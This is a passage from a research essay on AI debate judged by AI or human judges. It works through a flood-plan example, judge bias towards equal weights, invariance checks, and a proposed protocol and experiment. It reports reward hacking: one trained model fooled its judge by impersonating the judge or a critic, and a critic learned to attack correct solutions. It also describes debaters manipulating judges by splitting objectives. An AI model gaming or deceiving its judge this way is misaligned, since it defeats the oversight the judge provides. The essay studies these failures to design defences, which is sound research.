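Passing the check doesn't prove that a verdict is right. The table shows the weight given to cost and the winner under two judges, the one used so far and one with a stronger pull towards equal weights.

| List | Cost items | k = 0.3 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 3 | 0.512, A | 0.435, B |
| Wetland in three parts | 1 of 5 | 0.472, B | 0.355, B |
| Wetland and cost in three parts each | 3 of 7 | 0.540, A | 0.492, B |
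| Cost in three parts | 3 of 5 | 0.592, A | 0.595, A |
| Cost in two parts | 2 of 4 | 0.562, A | 0.535, A |

On the trees in the first three rows, the more biased judge picks Plan B every time and passes the check with the wrong answer. Most items on each of the three lists favour Plan B, so the bias always pushes the judge towards it. Adding the list that splits only cost exposes the problem. A set of trees should therefore include some that favour each side.

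A judge might also pass an invariance check easily because it pays no attention to the objectives. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested for this with 1,000 medical conversations by reversing the meaning of the grading criteria and leaving the answers unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed its verdict every time. The tested judge did so in only 16.8% of the pairs with answers from the model Gemma and 32.2% of those with answers from LLaMA.

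The remedy is to include a case where the verdict ought to change. The flood judge could read a version in which the town values a hectare at 0.5 million euros. The wetland is then worth 25 million euros, so Plan B should win. If the judge still picks Plan A, its stability on the other trees is weak evidence of good judgment.

No one should keep adjusting the judge's instructions just to make the check pass, either. Han and Kim looked for the parts of a grading rubric on which their five judges disagreed most, and had an AI model rewrite them. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards the researchers had set in advance. Rewording the trees until every copy of an AI judge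 gives the same verdict could likewise make the copies agree more without making them more accurate.

A model can also apply the right rule to the wrong scores. Pan and colleagues used 23 pairs of answers where all four human raters agreed that each answer was better than the other on something. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol should have given no verdict, but it named a winner in 16 of 45 valid attempts. In all 16, its own scores showed one answer dominating the other. If the judge in the flood example misread the injury figures this way, it would misread them on every tree.

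### What should happen after a failed check?

The most cautious response is to give no verdict. Pan and colleagues consider this the sound choice if nobody supplies a further assumption about the trade-offs. In training, withholding a verdict loses little more than one example, because the debaters can move on to another question. But a town that needs flood protection can't wait indefinitely, and doing nothing is also a choice with consequences for money, injuries and wetland.

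Averaging the weights always produces an answer, but the answer depends on which trees are included. The three lists that gave A, B, A have an average cost weight of 0.508, which narrowly favours Plan A. Adding the list with the wetland in 12 parts lowers the average to 0.489, which favours Plan B. Whoever supplies the most trees decides the outcome, as the longest list did before. Averaging makes more sense over repeated answers to one tree, where it reduces random variation, or over a set of trees whose biases cancel out.

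A trade-off question addresses the source of the conflict more directly. For the flood plans, the judge would say whether saving all 50 hectares is worth more or less than 16 million euros. The question doesn't mention birds or fish, so the number of items can't affect the answer. Pöyhönen recommends a version of this approach for human decision-makers, in which an analyst adds questions during the weighting to see what happens when someone divides an objective, and asks the person to explain any inconsistency.

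One or two answers may still not settle much. Pan and colleagues used up to four of each MultiPref rater's earlier choices between conflicting answers to narrow that rater's admissible weights. For two of the 80 raters, no set of weights fitted the choices. For the others, the narrower limits produced 110 new verdicts. Of the 106 that could be compared with a clear overall preference, 16 contradicted it (15.1%, against 0.7% for verdicts by dominance). Using up to eight choices didn't help, as 16 of 95 verdicts were still wrong by the same test. Three coarse ratings are a poor substitute for measurements in euros and hectares, and choices about other answers are less relevant than a question about the decision at hand. Even so, an answer close to the break-even point shouldn't settle the matter alone.

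In those cases, the judge can refer the decision to a person. HUMAINE gives some idea of how well these referrals target errors. A rule that weighted the four criteria equally and named a winner whenever one model led on more of them made 26,710 verdicts. The declared limits on the weights couldn't justify about 8% of these verdicts, and that 8% included 54% of the verdicts that contradicted the person's preference. Sorting the verdicts by dominance and then by the size of the lead would have selected the same cases for review, so the limits weren't essential for finding them. The test also didn't measure how many errors a reviewer would correct.

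The reviewer should be someone whose priorities are supposed to count, because other people's scores were bad at predicting a MultiPref rater's choice. Showing that person the disputed lists would repeat the problem, since people also give too much weight to an objective that has been split into several. A better approach would be to show them the agreed figures and ask about the price of the whole wetland.

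These checks take extra judgments. The three lists that gave A, B and A have 15 items in total, compared with 3 on the original list. Reading the debate five times for each list would mean 15 readings and 75 weights. The expense is modest for AI judges. Han and Kim paid about 237 dollars for nearly 130,000 requests, or less than a fifth of a cent each, though a debate is longer than the texts they used. Fifteen readings may be too many for human judges.

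Many decisions don't need the full check. If Plan B cost 100 million euros, the true weight of cost would be 60/74, or 0.811. At $k = 0.3$, no amount of splitting could push the judge's weight for cost below 0.567, so Plan A would win on every list. A rough estimate of how strongly a judge leans towards equal weights would show which debates are close enough to need the full check.

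## How would the defences work together, and how could they be tested?

Each defence has a gap that another can partly fill. A closed tree of objectives may leave out the fish, but keeping the tree open lets debaters make empty splits. A judge who rules badly on a challenge may still state a sensible price for the wetland. The protocol proposed below combines all four defences, and nobody appears to have tested it.

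1. The judge drafts the value tree from the question alone, before seeing either debater's answer.
2. Each debater submits one sealed structure challenge. The judge opens both together, and each side replies once.
3. The judge rules on the challenges and closes the tree.
4. The debaters argue about what range of outcomes the plans could really have, and the judge settles it as a question of fact.
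5. The judge states unit trade-offs for the full amounts at stake, while the debaters stay silent.
6. The debaters argue about the outcome of each plan.
7. A program calculates the verdict. Fresh judges then price the same outcomes under other trees, and the verdict stands if the same plan wins every time.

The judge learns the ranges before setting prices because the judge has to know that 50 hectares are at stake. The judge then sets the prices before hearing the main speeches, so that a moving passage about young fish can't inflate them.

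Suppose Plan B's debater tries one attack at each step:

| Step | Attack | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft | Answers that "Plan B protects birds, fish and clean water" | The judge hasn't seen the answer yet |
| 2. Challenges | Asks for birds, fish and water quality as three main objectives | Plan A's debater replies that all three describe the same 50 hectares |
| 3. Closing | Loses the ruling, then proposes "the local fishing industry" | Reopening the tree takes a new fact, and this is only a new name |
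| 4. Ranges | Proposes to score cost from 0 to 100 million euros | Neither plan could cost nothing or 100 million |
| 5. Prices | Wants the judge to price the last hectare and multiply by 50 | The question covers all 50 hectares |
| 6. Outcomes | Claims that Plan A would cause 16 serious injuries | Plan A's debater disputes the figure |
| 7. Check | Requests a tree with 12 wetland items to force a failure | A neutral author has already chosen the trees |

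The false injury figure is the most dangerous of these. With 16 injuries under Plan A, Plan B's advantages are worth 6 × 2 + 10 = 22 million euros, more than its extra cost of 20 million. Neither the tree nor the prices would expose the error, so this step relies on debate's usual hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

Some of the other attacks have to get past two steps. Even if the judge accepted the absurd cost scale, it wouldn't affect the program's result, because ranges cancel out once the judge has stated prices. If the judge wrongly accepted three wetland objectives, they might price the three at 6, 6 and 5 million euros, and Plan B would win by 1 million. But a fresh judge who priced the wetland as a whole at 10 million would choose Plan A, so the check would fail.

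### Where the defences conflict

Fresh judges have to state their own prices in the final check, because the check would be meaningless if the program reused the recorded prices on every tree. One of their trees should be coarser than the original, with a single price for everything Plan B protects, and one should be finer.

Structure challenges also conflict with the need to let good objectives in. Telling Plan A's debater to challenge only empty splits wouldn't be enough. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers told a critic to confirm correct solutions to maths problems, but rewarded it when the judge rejected them. The critic learned to attack correct solutions anyway, sometimes by nitpicking the wording of the problem. Allowing each side only one short challenge would limit this, though a debater may need more room to explain a subtle case of double counting.

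### Reopening a closed tree

The sharpest conflict is between closing the tree and learning something important afterwards. Li and colleagues avoid it by assuming that everyone agrees at the start on how to combine the sub-claims. The flood judge may only hear about the fish in step 6, so the protocol needs a rule for reopening the tree. One possible rule lets each debater ask once, before the last round, on three conditions:

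- The request states a fact that the judge hadn't heard when setting the prices, and the opponent may dispute it.
- A copy of the judge saved at step 5 confirms that the old price didn't cover this fact. A human judge would instead consult a note written at the time.
- The judge reprices the whole branch, or adds a new one if the fact belongs to none of them. All other prices stay the same.

Under this rule, news about the fish can still win the debate for Plan B, but only if it raises the judge's price for the wetland enough. The debater can't gain by dividing the wetland because the judge gives one price for all of it.

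The limit of one request matters because only the losing side gains from reopening. Suppose an empty request has a 10% chance of wrongly changing the verdict. Five such requests would have a 41% chance of wrongly changing it at least once. A debater with several small but real objectives should therefore put them all in one request. Two benefits worth 4 million euros each would change the verdict together, though neither would alone.

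The judge could still respond to the debater's eloquence instead of the fact. To reduce that risk, the judge could reconsider the branch's weight after reading one plain sentence that both debaters accept as accurate, without knowing how much that weight must increase to change the winner.

### When the judge disagrees with the calculation

Calculating the verdict makes it harder for a clever closing speech to sway the result, but it also discards the judge's overall impression. That impression might include something the tree left out, such as the fact that the town can repay a debt but can't restore the wetland.

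An experiment in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights* (John and Edwards, 1978) gives some reason to prefer the calculation. The researchers taught nine students to price diamonds. For each of 100 diamonds, a student saw ratings from 0 to 10 for cut, colour, clarity and carat weight, guessed the price and then saw the true price. Each point of carat weight added 400 to the price, each point of cut 200, each point of clarity 100 and each point of colour 50.

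Over the last 50 diamonds, the median correlation between a student's guesses and the true prices was 0.76. Someone who weighted all four ratings equally would have scored 0.73, and someone who looked only at carat weight would have scored 0.84. Yet across this experiment and a second one, scores calculated from students' stated weights closely matched scores calculated from the true weights. People may be better at stating their priorities than at applying them to a whole option.

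But the diamonds' prices depended almost entirely on those four ratings, so an overall impression could add little. Real decisions are less clear-cut. In *Comparing Hierarchical and Nonhierarchical Weighting Methods for Eliciting Multiattribute Value Models*, 37 people rated three energy options and weighted the objectives. Groups with different overall favourites still agreed substantially in their assessments. Their overall choices may have reflected something missing from the tree of objectives, or may not have followed from the assessments.

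The flood judge could record an overall choice before seeing the calculated result. If the two differ, someone asks the judge what the calculation missed. If the judge says the wetland is irreplaceable, the judge can reprice it, and Plan B wins if the new price is above 0.32 million euros per hectare. If the judge can't name anything, a person reviews the case. Letting the overall choice overrule the calculation would give Plan B's debater an easy way around every other step. The follow-up question also gives that debater another chance to raise the price, so a test should record how often the question changes the verdict.

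### How many extra judgments does this take?

An ordinary debate needs one verdict. Under this protocol, the flood judge drafts a tree, rules on two challenges, settles three ranges, states two prices and records an overall choice, which makes nine judgments. (Cost needs no price because it is already in euros.)

The check needs one price on the coarser tree, two on the original and four on a tree that splits the wetland into three parts. Having three fresh judges price each tree adds nine readings of the debate and 21 prices. The total is 30 judgments, or 34 if both debaters ask to reopen the tree and the judge has to reprice a branch each time.

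Asking a person to state the weights they give each objective is demanding, but it takes less effort than inferring those weights from their judgments. One inference method in *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights in Additive Utility* estimates a person's weights from ten or fifteen overall assessments.

More answers from an AI judge may also reveal inconsistencies that no debater caused. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models on choices involving flights, apartments and hotels in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, and found large inconsistencies that no single set of preferences could explain. This is another reason for an AI judge to apply the town's prices instead of its own.

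### Judges with known trade-offs

To test the protocol, researchers need judges whose verdicts can be marked right or wrong. They could adapt the diamond experiments by showing each judge 100 invented flood plans. The judge guesses what each plan is worth to a fictional town, then sees the town's figure, which is based on 2 million euros per injury and 0.2 million per hectare. The judge learns from examples because a judge with a price list could calculate the answer during the debate, leaving little for a debater to distort.

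The training won't work for everyone, so researchers should test the judges before the debates. *Learning and Recovering Additive and Multiplicative Value Functions* (John and von Winterfeldt, 1982) reports an earlier diamond study in which the median correlation reached 0.93 after 60 or 120 trials, well above the 0.76 that John and Edwards found. But someone who considered only carat weight could still get a high correlation, so choices between closely matched plans would make a better test.

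John and von Winterfeldt also taught some students to value diamonds by rules that don't simply add up the ratings. The same method could show what the protocol does when the additive model is wrong, for example when a hectare matters more to the town if many people get hurt.

A lesson about a fictional town may be easier to override than a person's own priorities, so a second group of judges could instead state their own prices before the debate. Carro and colleagues did something similar with beliefs about facts. They recorded each judge's view beforehand, hid it from the debaters, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with the wrong general belief. In the flood experiment, each plan should be the right choice in half of the decisions. For example, if Plan B cost 50 million euros, its benefits of 14 million would outweigh its extra cost of 10 million.

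AI judges could learn the town's values from examples in the prompt, but they would need the same test. *JudgeProfile* cautions that a model may weigh things differently from one question to the next, so a single set of weights may not describe it.

### The missing experiment

Each debate would have seven versions. One is ordinary. In four others, the debater for either Plan A or Plan B uses either splitting or range manipulation. The last two include a real new objective that favours one of the plans. Judges learn during training that the town values this objective, such as fishing income, but the draft tree they receive leaves it out.

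Researchers would run each of the seven versions with no defence, with each of the four defences alone and with the full protocol. That makes 7 × 6 = 42 combinations. Each person would judge only one debate.

Assigning the manipulation to either side follows Liu and colleagues' study of detective stories. Let $P_A$ be the share of judges who choose Plan A when its own debater manipulates, and $P_B$ the share who choose Plan A when Plan B's debater does. The shift towards the manipulator is then

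$$\text{shift} = \frac{P_A - P_B}{2}$$

If the shares are 60% and 42%, the shift is 9 percentage points, whichever plan is better. An abstention can count as half a choice for each plan.

Unlike in the detective stories, the opponent must be free to respond, because challenging a split is one of the defences. Challenges make a debate longer, so the comparison debates should have an equally long extra round about facts.

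The experiment has four main outcomes:

- **Shift towards the manipulated side.** A working defence should bring this close to zero.
- **Agreement with the prior trade-offs.** This is the share of verdicts that favour the better plan, along with the average loss in euros from wrong ones.
- **Abstentions.** Pan and colleagues measure the share of cases a rule decides separately from its errors on those cases. A protocol that decides only 40 debates out of 100 and gets 2 wrong has an error rate of 5%, but it leaves most questions open.
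- **Loss of legitimate new objectives.** This is the share of debates with a real new objective in which the judge should have changed the verdict but didn't.

A defence that ignored everything the debaters said about the objectives would do perfectly on the first measure and terribly on the last.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose splitting shifts verdicts by 8.6 points, as the tactics in the detective stories did. The experiment would then need about 265 judges per combination, or 11,130 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a defence that removes the whole shift. Liu and colleagues paid participants 18 dollars an hour. At that rate, if training and judging took each judge an hour and a half, the pay alone would come to about 300,000 dollars.

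AI judges could run the full set first. Human judges could then test only the full protocol against no defence, which would take 3,710 judges and about $100,000, plus the extra readers for the check.

### Debaters trained to win

Scripted attacks show whether a defence stops a known move. Debaters who train on verdicts may find others, so the experiment should include them.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first evidence that training models to win debates helps judges find the right answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model judging the solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments in which it impersonated the judge or a critic.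 Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

With a critic trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%. But the critic needed a strict word limit, because without one it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. In a flood debate, a debater with unlimited space might similarly learn to keep adding objectives.

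*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of debaters and judges on programming and logic puzzles, without training them. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in only three of the five. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Before relying on structure challenges, researchers could test whether the debater spots empty splits more reliably than the judge.

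All of these tasks have answers that someone can check, as do the long-context reasoning tasks on which Guan and Hou trained agents for prover-estimator debate in *When Debate Fails*. Using judges with known trade-offs would make the flood decisions checkable too. Researchers could then study debate training on questions about priorities without assuming that everyone has the same ones.

Selecting from a model's outputs can substitute for full training in these tests and takes less compute. The research group Arcadia Alignment had models write many solutions and critiques for the same problem, then selected those the judge favoured most. On a set of programming problems, selecting solutions this way raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic removed that effect, and selecting critiques the same way made no clear further difference.

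The largest version of Arcadia Alignment's method used about 52,500 model calls per question and cost about 500 dollars. For the flood plans, ten opening speeches with ten replies to each would take 110 calls, or about a dollar at the same average price. The method mostly finds tactics that the model already uses fairly often. If a model splits objectives in one speech out of a thousand, ten attempts will include a split only about 1% of the time. Training could make such a rare tactic common if it wins debates.

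Researchers should train debaters separately under each defence, because a debater trained only against an undefended judge has had no chance to look for loopholes in the protocol. AI judges would supply the verdicts during training, and people would then judge debates about new decisions. If a debater wins more often while the verdicts agree less with the town's trade-offs, it has learned to exploit the judge. Researchers could tell whether splitting is the reason by comparing how finely the debater divides the objectives that favour each side.
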